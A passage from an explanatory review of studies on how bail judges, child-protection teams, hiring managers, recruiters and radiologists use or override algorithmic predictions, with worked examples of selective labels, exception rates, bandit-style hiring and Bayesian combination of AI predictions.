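The extra misconduct amounts to about 300 offences a year, including missed court dates. These judges saw the algorithm's scores and could have matched its performance by releasing people in order of their scores. The New York judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues compared with an algorithm in simulations had not seen its scores.

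The comparison with chance is the least certain of the three results. A court that released defendants by lottery would have a misconduct rate of about 14.7 per cent, the estimate for all defendants, however many it released. The actual rate among those released was 15.9 per cent. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so if both figures are right, the people they jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 per cent if released, lower than that of the people they let go. If the true figure for all defendants were one standard error higher, at 15.7 per cent, the rate among those jailed would have been nearly 15 per cent, and judges would have done only slightly worse than a lottery. Given the standard error in the table, the share of judges who did worse than chance could also be anywhere from about 42 to 97 per cent.

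The share of judges who beat the algorithm is also uncertain, with a range from zero to about 22 per cent. Better evidence that judges differ in skill comes from splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When one judge's estimated misconduct rate relative to the algorithm was one point higher than another's in the earlier half, it was 0.69 points higher on average in the later half (standard error 0.27).

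The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that judges looked unskilled only because they were trying to prevent something other than total misconduct. At least 74 per cent of judges also did worse than the algorithm within every group of defendants the researchers examined, whether grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. Judges may still have shown mercy for reasons that the data don't record.

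The city's algorithm was a simple points system. A more sophisticated one, built with the method Kleinberg and colleagues used, would have reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and 95 per cent of judges did worse than it.

### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to pick out the best 10 per cent, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contains judges who were each at least 90 per cent likely to do worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contains everyone else. Compared with the algorithm, misconduct was 3.5 points higher for the weaker group and 1.5 points lower for the stronger group.

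Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. A cap on overrides would therefore restrain good judges as much as bad ones. In hiring, by contrast, Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who overrode more often made worse hires, as Angelova and colleagues note.

Experience, sex, race, politics and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this may be a coincidence, because it was the only one of many characteristics tested that predicted a judge's group.

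To test whether private information explained the gap, the researchers built a "predicted judge" for each group, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. Each was a model of how the group usually decided whom to release, given the facts the algorithm used. The two predicted judges performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The real judges in the stronger group did better than their predicted judge, while those in the weaker group did worse than theirs. Information outside the algorithm's data therefore seems to have helped the stronger group and misled the weaker one. Part of this contrast arises because the researchers sorted judges by the behavior of the people each judge released, so luck would also make the stronger group look better than predicted.

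The reports give some idea of what misled the weaker judges. Compared with the stronger judges, they were less willing to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or about whom the pretrial officer had raised a concern, although those facts do predict misconduct.

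Among defendants with the same score, weaker judges also set money bail 9.9 percentage points more often. To set money bail, a judge has to guess what the defendant can afford, because the report contains no information about finances. If the guess is wrong, a low-risk defendant may stay in jail because he can't pay a small sum, while a riskier one pays and leaves. Stronger judges more often released people on other conditions, such as supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems.

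This difference makes it less clear that the stronger judges knew something the algorithm did not. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if they are no better than the algorithm at predicting who is dangerous. In the comparison, skill at setting release conditions would then look like skill at choosing whom to release.

Judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, judges were 5.4 percentage points less likely to release other defendants, and then they returned to normal. The drop was 5.6 points among weaker judges, while stronger judges barely changed. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion,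 and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' release rate about 12 points below normal at its lowest.

The algorithm had recommended releasing most of the people detained as a result. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one percentage point for white defendants. The extra detentions did not noticeably reduce misconduct among those still released, which suggests that judges were overreacting and had not learned anything useful about risk.

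The researchers also asked 28 of the judges what they considered when deciding whether to set money bail. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race. The survey is only suggestive because it covered so few judges, but the answers match the differences in the court records. A future version of the algorithm could include some of the facts the stronger judges relied on.

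### A judge who did better than the score

In the Dane County trial, the judge did better alone than the score would have done, at least in avoiding needless cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: demanding cash bail from someone whom the police would not have rearrested, and releasing, on a promise to return, someone whom the police then rearrest. The judge agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often when able to see it, but seeing it did not significantly change how often the judge made either error, overall or for any group by race or sex.

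Judges made every decision in the trial, so the researchers could estimate the score's errors only within a range. The range was narrow enough to be useful because, when the score's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher. If a judge released someone despite a recommendation for cash bail, the records show whether cash bail would have been unnecessary.

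Following the score would have led to more needless cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge alone, but there was no clear difference in how many released people the police would have rearrested. Which did better depends on how bad each error is. The judge alone was clearly preferable if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, down to 0.01, neither was clearly preferable.

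The researchers also gave Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, the facts used to calculate the score, but no other information about the defendants. They had it choose between cash bail and release. It too would have imposed far more needless cash bail than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3 dates from 2024.

The best rule the researchers found would show the judge the score only for defendants with fairly high scores for both missing court and committing a new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. This would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

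### Why the two studies can both be right

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm, while the judge in Dane County did better on at least one kind of error. One reason may be that Angelova and colleagues move the algorithm's cut-off until it releases as many people as the judge before comparing the two, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with the algorithm's original recommendations.

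Suppose the police would rearrest 25 of 100 defendants if the court released them all. The judge detains 20. A judge who followed the score's recommendations would detain 40, but a different cut-off would limit detention to the 20 defendants rated riskiest.

| | Detained | Released and rearrested | Needlessly detained | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Score with its own cut-off | 40 | 11 | 26 | 37 |
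| Score with the judge's release rate | 20 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The score makes eight more errors than the judge when it uses its own cut-off, but two fewer when it releases the same share of defendants as the judge. It ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its cut-off is too harsh. If Dane County resembles this court, both studies could be right about judges in general. Comparing judges with the score's own recommendations doesn't show whether the score's errors come from a harsh cut-off or a poor ranking.

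The example also shows why the relative harm of the two errors matters more in one study than in the other. Following the score's own recommendations would prevent six rearrests but add 14 needless detentions. A court would find this worthwhile if it considered a rearrest more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. If the score is instead used to detain the same number of people as the judge did, the court doesn't have to weigh one error against the other. Each additional risky person detained then means one fewer harmless person detained, so the score makes fewer errors of both kinds.

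The Dane County trial also involved only one judge. If about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, the Dane County judge may just have been a good one. A trial with one judge can show that a judge can beat an algorithm, but not how often judges do. Angelova and colleagues could compare judges because they had data on 62 of them.

The tools also differed. The city developed its algorithm for its own courts, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, a standard score, with a separate formula that turned the score into recommendations. The decisions differed somewhat too. In Dane County the choice was between cash bail and release on a promise, and some people given cash bail paid it and went home. The city's figures count the people who stayed in jail.

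Finally, the two studies measure different effects. The city's judges had the algorithm in every case, so nobody knows how they would have decided without it. Those who did worse than the algorithm may still have done better than they would have without it. Those who beat it might have done just as well on their own, in which case combining judge and algorithm gained nothing. The Dane County trial does measure the effect of seeing the score, but the analysis uses only about 40 per cent of the cases, and the full data could change the result.

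### Using a score without following it

The phone call that reports a family is an obvious source of private information for child protection workers. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to discuss calls to a hotline. They have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each family, and they investigate about 30 per cent.

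The county's algorithm predicts the chance that the authorities will take a child into foster care within two years, shown as a score from 1 to 20. It relies mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and has no information about the current call. A child with no history may therefore have a low score even if the caller reports sexual abuse, which state law requires the team to investigate. Another child may have a high score because of past problems when the current call describes no abuse or neglect.

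Between November 2020 and March 2022, a trial involving 4,681 children randomly determined whether teams could see each household's score. Teams with access wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of cases. Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to find out what happened to the children.

Access to the scores reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent. It also reduced an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations. Teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, but they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

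The workers' notes suggest how a score could help a team that didn't simply follow it. The score was based almost entirely on records that the workers could already look up. When the score summarised this history for them, they talked more about other details, such as who lived in the household and how its circumstances had changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool let workers pay more attention to the current allegation. Workers may also have considered how much good an investigation would do, which is different from how much danger the child is in. Another visit may achieve little for a family whose problems are serious but unchanged.

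The evidence for fewer hospital visits is encouraging but not overwhelming. The fall in the index is only just significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.046), and the researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the method of combining them. Several of the reductions in individual kinds of visit are significant only among children referred in the first year of the trial, a group the researchers hadn't planned to analyse separately.

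It is even less certain whether the teams and the algorithm did better together than either would have done alone. The trial shows that teams did better with the algorithm than without it, but for legal and practical reasons it could not test letting the algorithm decide alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done, and concluded that teams with the tool would probably beat it. They also estimated that requiring an investigation above a certain score would not have helped.

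These workers had an advantage over the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city because they knew that the score left out the current allegation, and so where their own information was likely to matter. The judges, too, had facts that the algorithm lacked, but they had to work out for themselves which ones predicted misconduct, and the weaker judges often relied on the wrong ones. The bail algorithm also predicted the outcomes that the judges were supposed to prevent, which left them less to add.

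Workers in another trial followed the scores more closely. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where chance determined whether supervisors saw a risk score. Seeing the score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, perhaps partly because more children were in foster care and no longer lived with the families that prompted the first reports.

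## What happens when employers use predictions to choose whom to hire?

Employers have more reasons than bail judges to overrule a prediction. An employer may want someone who works fast, stays for years and gets on with colleagues, but a prediction often covers only one of these. A manager who turns down the applicant with the best score may want something that the score doesn't measure.

The manager may also have aims that the employer doesn't share. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites an ethnographic study by Rivera, in which recruiters at elite professional firms favoured applicants who shared their hobbies. One recruiter said of an applicant, "She plays squash. Anyone who plays squash I love".

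The selective labels problem is also worse in hiring than in bail decisions. New York's judges released most defendants, but the company that Li and colleagues studied made offers to only 1.1 per cent of applicants and hired 0.6 per cent. It couldn't observe how well the other applicants would have done the job, including those who declined its offers.

### Job tests and the managers who overruled them

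Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced the same job test when hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered online questions about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm used the records of earlier workers to determine which answers mattered, and gave each applicant a green, yellow or red score. About half of applicants scored green, a third yellow and a fifth red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred.

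Hoffman and colleagues mainly measured how long new workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The test was introduced at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while allowing for differences between locations and over time. Across nearly 266,000 hires, testing lengthened stays by 0.23 log points, or just over 25 per cent. The share who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Other employers might gain less, since the firms that bought the test may have been those that expected the most from it.

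The test therefore helped even though managers could ignore it. To find out whether managers improved on it when they overruled it, the economists compared managers who did so often with managers who did so rarely. Their reasoning rests on a model in which a manager's payoff from hiring someone is

payoff = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else about the applicant that appeals to the manager, and k is the weight the manager puts on b. The manager knows b and has some private information about a, perhaps from an interview. Managers with better private information make more exceptions, meaning hires that go against the test. Managers also make more exceptions if k is larger, but those extra exceptions make the hires worse.

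Suppose applicants rated green stay 110 days on average and those rated yellow stay 98. One manager hires a yellow applicant over a green one only after learning something that suggests the applicant will stay 130 days, so each exception raises the average. Another manager makes exceptions for yellow applicants who play squash, which has no bearing on how long they stay, so these hires average 98 days instead of 110. If managers made exceptions only because of private information, those who made the most exceptions should have had the longest-staying hires.

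The number of exceptions also depends on who applies, so the economists divided it by the largest number the manager could have made:

exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens and yellows not hired)] / largest possible number

For example, suppose ten green, five yellow and five red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. Hiring the yellow applicant ahead of the seven remaining greens counts as seven exceptions. The manager could have made at most 60 exceptions, by hiring four reds ahead of all 15 greens and yellows, so the exception rate is 7/60, or about 12 per cent. The average rate in the data was 22 per cent.

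Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6 per cent shorter. The test also lengthened stays less where exceptions were common, by 0.09 log points at a location with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, compared with 0.23 at a location with an average rate.

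Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know more. The evidence can't distinguish bias from error. In the model, b could represent a preference for squash players or a manager's sincere but misplaced confidence in their own interviewing.

### Were the exceptions really mistakes?

The firms' records show whom managers hired but not whom they made offers to, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have overruled the test. This could produce the same pattern without any bias. For example, managers filling unattractive jobs might face more refusals and also lose workers sooner. The result held when the economists looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. That makes it less likely that managers hired yellow applicants only because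 they had run out of green ones, but doesn't rule it out, because several green applicants could still have declined.

To check whether the green applicants whom managers passed over were unusually weak, the economists looked at those whom the firm hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, although this estimate is imprecise. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red. This is direct evidence against the managers' choices, but it covers only greens who were eventually hired, and they may have been better than those who never were.

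Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster work. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, which averaged 8.4 units. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who produced 0.11 fewer units per hour (standard error 0.095). This estimate gives no sign that exceptions raised productivity, though it is too imprecise to show clearly that they lowered it.

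The firms may have been right to allow exceptions even if the managers were biased. In the model, a biased manager with very good information can choose better than the test alone. Firms could limit the number of exceptions instead of banning them, although Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers may have more useful private information when they hire for complex jobs or teamwork. The managers in the study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

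### Testing an algorithm without telling the recruiters

Nobody randomised which managers made exceptions, but Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports an experiment that randomised whether an algorithm or a person chose whom to interview. It took place at a large company that was hiring software engineers, where recruiters normally read each résumé and decided whom to interview.

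Such an experiment has to overcome two difficulties besides selective labels. First, the algorithm and the recruiters will choose many of the same people, and the success of those people can't be used to tell which method is better. Second, recruiters who learn what the algorithm chose may change their decisions. In most companies recruiters can look up any application, so a recruiter might notice that someone they had rejected got an interview anyway, and judge later applicants differently.

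The company trained the algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm used only information from the résumé, including how often each word appeared. It scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and recruiters decided whether to interview the other half. The company's database recorded the automatic interviews as if a recruiter had approved them, and neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

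Recruiters left to themselves interviewed about 50 per cent of the applicants whom the algorithm had approved. Automatic interviews raised this to about 80 per cent, and most of the others had withdrawn. The extra 30 interviews per 100 applicants went to people the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill estimates how many of them succeeded by comparing the two halves:

success rate = extra job offers / extra interviews

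About 37 per cent of the extra interviews led to a job offer. The applicants in these interviews were 14 per cent more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had chosen, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted. This measure is crude because a good programmer may need fewer lines, although colleagues did review all the code. The 2020 draft also has placeholders for some comparisons, so the design deserves more confidence than the exact figures.

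The algorithm did better than the recruiters because it weighed the contents of the résumé better, not because it had extra information. A small number of facts accounted for most of the gain. The algorithm chose more people who lacked an employee referral, had no work experience or had a degree from a less famous college. Interviewers rated its choices higher for leadership and cultural fit but no higher for general aptitude, although people often assume that humans are better at judging soft skills.

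Recruiters agreed with the algorithm more often when they knew what it had chosen. When they judged its choices without knowing about the algorithm, they agreed with 60 per cent, excluding applicants who had withdrawn. When the company told them which applicants the algorithm had chosen, they agreed with 85 per cent. They also rated these applicants from 1 to 5, but adding the ratings to the algorithm's score did not improve predictions of who would pass. However, they gave the ratings after learning that the algorithm had approved the applicant, which may have discouraged them from using their own knowledge. Recruiters may also be less attentive when they have a good algorithm. Dell'Acqua tested this possibility with 181 recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

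### How an algorithm can learn from inconsistent recruiters

The algorithm did better than the recruiters even though it learned from their decisions. Cowgill argues that this was possible because the recruiters were inconsistent. They sometimes interviewed someone they would usually have rejected, perhaps because they were in a good mood or a different recruiter read the file. These chance interviews worked like small experiments, and the algorithm learned from the results.

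In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two applicants, one with a familiar background and one without. Suppose the unfamiliar applicant would pass the interview 60 per cent of the time and the familiar one 30 per cent. The recruiter prefers familiar applicants but sometimes picks the other one by chance. The company's data show who received an offer but not who had an interview, so an applicant who had no interview looks the same as one who failed. The algorithm then always picks the type that received more offers in the past.

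| Per 100 pairs of applicants | Recruiter picks the unfamiliar one 40 times | Recruiter picks the unfamiliar one 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Past offers to unfamiliar applicants | 24 | 12 |
| Past offers to familiar applicants | 18 | 24 |
| Type the algorithm picks | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
| Total offers with the recruiter | 42 | 36 |
| Total offers with the algorithm | 60 | 30 |

The inconsistent recruiter gave unfamiliar applicants enough chances for their higher success rate to show in the data. The more consistent recruiter did not, so the algorithm copies that recruiter's bias and applies it every time, which makes the results worse. If q is the share of times the recruiter picks the unfamiliar applicant, p₁ that applicant's chance of passing and p₀ the familiar one's, the algorithm corrects the bias when

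q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

In the example, q has to exceed one-third. If unfamiliar applicants were even better, with a 90 per cent chance of passing, q would only have to exceed one-quarter. Worse biases therefore take less inconsistency to correct. The abstract of *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill 2019) adds that experts' decisions may be poor training data because experts are too consistent.

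The argument depends on the inconsistency being random. If recruiters interviewed unfamiliar applicants only when they had noticed something promising that wasn't in the data, those applicants would succeed unusually often, and the algorithm would overrate everyone with a similar résumé. Cowgill's model rules this out by assuming that recruiters have no useful private information. This assumption is more plausible for recruiters who only read résumés than for those who meet the applicants.

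### Choosing unfamiliar applicants on purpose

An algorithm learns from the accidental experiments that inconsistent recruiters create, but those experiments end when it replaces the recruiters. Li and colleagues designed an algorithm that experiments deliberately. They compare hiring to what statisticians call a contextual bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler has to divide their money between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. An employer similarly has to choose between applicants like those who did well before and applicants it knows little about.

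The usual approach, supervised learning, estimates each applicant's chance of success from past cases and picks the applicant with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues' alternative picks the applicant with the highest plausible chance, called the upper confidence bound. Suppose a company has interviewed thousands of people like the first applicant, whose estimated chance is 12 per cent, give or take 1 point. The second applicant has a rare background and an estimated chance of 10 per cent, give or take 6 points. Supervised learning picks the first applicant. Li and colleagues' algorithm picks the second, whose chance could plausibly be as high as 16 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the first. If people like the second applicant do badly, their estimate falls and its range narrows, so the algorithm stops picking them. If they do well, the company has found good workers it would otherwise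 have missed.

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained the algorithms on the applications from 2016 and 2017 and used the later ones for the comparison.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
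| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms found far more people whom the company would hire than its recruiters did, and both chose more women. Compared with the recruiters' choices, supervised learning cut the share of black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it, although it was not programmed to aim for diversity. These groups made up 13 per cent of applicants and less than 5 per cent of hires, so the estimates for them were more uncertain. The exploring algorithm led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than supervised learning did.

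The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people they chose. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways:

- They looked only at people the company had interviewed. It hired those with high scores from either algorithm much more often than those with low scores, but the applicants whom recruiters would normally favour did no better than the rest.
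- They used the results of interviewed applicants to estimate how similar applicants would have done, which produced the rates in the table. This assumes that recruiters had no useful private information, which is reasonable because they saw little beyond the online application.
- They used the random assignment of applications to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. The people whom strict recruiters chose did no better in later interviews, which suggests that strict recruiters were not spotting hidden talent.

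The algorithms do better under all three methods, but the methods measure quality by whether the company hired the person. If its interviewers prefer squash players, an algorithm that predicts their decisions will favour them too. For the few workers with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores were more closely related to ratings and promotions than the scores from a model that imitated the recruiters, but Li and colleagues describe this evidence as noisy. The comparison is also a simulation on past records in which no recruiter saw the scores, so we don't know how many of the unfamiliar applicants a recruiter would have agreed to interview.

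Cowgill's algorithm used ordinary supervised learning and chose more people from racial minorities, but Li and colleagues' supervised algorithm chose fewer. One explanation, from Cowgill's theory, is that recruiters at the company he studied may have given such applicants more chances in the past, but neither study tests this.

### When AI conducts the interview

An AI system can also collect the information and leave a person to evaluate it. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) describe an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose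 between the two. The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test, and a human recruiter decided whether to offer them a job.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

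The gain in the last row came from extra offers and from more people turning up after accepting one, not from people interviewed by AI staying longer once they had started. In both groups, about 82 per cent of those who started were still there a month later. That is still a good result, because recruiters who had become less selective might have hired people who soon left.

Recruiters may have made more offers partly because the AI interviews covered more topics. In the transcripts, half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the human ones. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel argue that human interviewers vary in how they do the job, which adds noise to what the firm learns about applicants. The AI agent was more consistent but still adapted its questions. However, 5 per cent of applicants refused to go on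 talking to an AI, and 7 per cent of interviews had technical failures.

Recruiters gave the AI interviews slightly better marks, averaging 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90 for their own, but they relied on these marks less. A mark one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10.0 percentage points when recruiters had conducted the interview and by 7.1 points when AI had. Recruiters seem to have given the language test more weight instead. We can't tell from the experiment whether this caution was justified. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI interview as to review their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

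Before seeing the results, 61 per cent of the recruiters expected the AI interviews to be worse, but 78 per cent of the applicants who could choose picked the AI agent. The applicants who picked the AI had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human interviewer, so offering a choice could affect which applicants each method attracts.

The 2026 version finds no decline in the productivity of the people hired. However, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes the productivity evidence as narrower than the rest. The jobs were also entry-level with high turnover, so staying a month is meaningful. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

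### Recruiters and language models

Recruiters now also use language models to prepare the material they judge. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals, who believed that they had the final say at every stage. Surati and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless influenced decisions by shaping the information the recruiters used. If a model leaves something out of a résumé summary, the recruiter may never know to correct it. The interviews show how recruiters see their work, but not how many decisions changed.

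In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people reviewed résumés for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI models that favoured some racial groups. Participants followed biased recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Taking a test of their unconscious associations beforehand made them 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates the AI was biased against. No real jobs were at stake, so participants may have taken less care than an employer would.

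Relying on an algorithm can also reduce bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that evaluators without AI scores rated women lower than men, and that showing them the scores closed the gap. A later field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), tracked applicants and found that an AI assessment predicted their later employment much better than human recruiters did. Tracking applicants this way helps avoid the selective labels problem, because it also provides outcomes for applicants the firm didn't hire. But finding work also depends on other employers' preferences, so it is an imperfect measure of how well someone would do the job.

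When employers rely on the same algorithm, they may all reject the same people, a risk that a study of one firm would miss. Suppose four employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, about 6 per cent of people who apply to all four will be rejected by all of them, compared with 50 per cent if the employers use the same score and cut-off. Researchers interviewed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) studied employers that used the same screening company, pymetrics. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were screened out of all four, which is substantially different from the rate that independent decisions would produce. In an earlier study, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the corresponding rate was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce.

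## Why do experts misuse predictions that are more accurate than they are?

Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but court records don't show whether they ignored its scores or combined them badly with other evidence. In an experiment, researchers can ask experts for their estimates with and without a prediction, and compare these with the estimate implied by probability theory.

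### Combining a prediction with other evidence

The correct method is Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply to odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When an expert sees a prediction, the rule is

new odds = odds from the expert's own evidence × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = Pr(prediction | condition present, own evidence) / Pr(prediction | condition absent, own evidence)

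Among patients who already look the same to the expert, the likelihood ratio measures how much more often this prediction occurs when the condition is present than when it is absent.

Suppose 1,000 patients have chest X-rays and 200 of them have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on 320 of the X-rays, and half of those patients have pneumonia. An algorithm gives 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of pneumonia, and 30 per cent of them have it.

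| Number of patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Radiologist sees a shadow | 160 | 160 |
| Algorithm predicts 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Both | 48 | 72 |

A radiologist who sees a shadow and a prediction of 30 per cent should conclude that the patient has a 40 per cent chance of pneumonia. The shadow alone implies a 50 per cent chance, or odds of 1. Among patients with a shadow, the algorithm predicts 30 per cent for 48 of the 160 who have pneumonia and 72 of the 160 who don't, so the likelihood ratio is 2/3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 2/3, which is a 40 per cent chance. The bottom row of the table gives the same answer, since 48 of the 120 patients with a shadow and a 30 per cent prediction have pneumonia.

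A radiologist who underweights the prediction moves in the right direction but stops too soon, perhaps at 45 per cent.

Treating the prediction as independent of the shadow is a different mistake. This radiologist considers how often the algorithm predicts 30 per cent among all patients, not only those with a shadow. The likelihood ratio is then (60/200)/(140/800), or about 1.71, and the radiologist's estimate rises to 63 per cent, even though the algorithm's estimate was lower than the radiologist's. The algorithm's prediction already takes the shadow into account, and 30 per cent is reassuring for a patient with a shadow. The radiologist finds it worrying because it is above the 20 per cent average for all patients.

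If a further scan is worthwhile only when the chance exceeds 55 per cent, this radiologist makes the right decision without the algorithm and the wrong one with it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) prove that underweighting the algorithm's prediction cannot alone turn a right decision into a wrong one, provided the expert gives their own evidence its full weight. The expert's estimate then moves towards the correct one without passing it, so the decision changes only if it was wrong before.

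Agarwal and colleagues (a different team from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) describe both errors with a formula that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log(reported odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from own evidence)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap. A person whose b is smaller than d gives the prediction too little weight compared with their own evidence (automation neglect), and a person whose b is larger than d gives it too much (automation bias). The radiologist who stopped at 45 per cent had a b of 0.5.

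### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists. Most came through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 came through a hospital group in Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each possible condition, they used a slider to report how likely it was and recommended whether to follow it up.

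The AI was CheXpert, an image-recognition model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Its only input was the X-ray, and its output was a probability for each condition. Radiologists normally also see a patient history, with the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment randomised whether radiologists saw the AI's predictions, this history, both or neither.

The 227 radiologists took part in three versions of the experiment:

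- 159 radiologists read 15 different patients under each of the four conditions.
- 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to assess every patient. The researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50 per cent. Assessing every patient avoids the selective labels problem, but "accuracy" here means agreement with this panel, which could be wrong. The panel saw the patient histories and the AI did not, so the comparison, if anything, favours the radiologists.

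The main results concern two broad conditions, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Given a random case with the condition and a random case without it, the AI ranked the first as more likely to have it 85 per cent of the time. The AI did better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own report would have ranked the two correctly 88 per cent of the time.

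When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the probabilities they reported moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's. But on average their reports came no closer to the panel's verdict, and the radiologists took about 4 per cent longer. Seeing the patient history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between report and verdict by 4 per cent. The radiologists therefore had useful private information but did not combine it well with the prediction.

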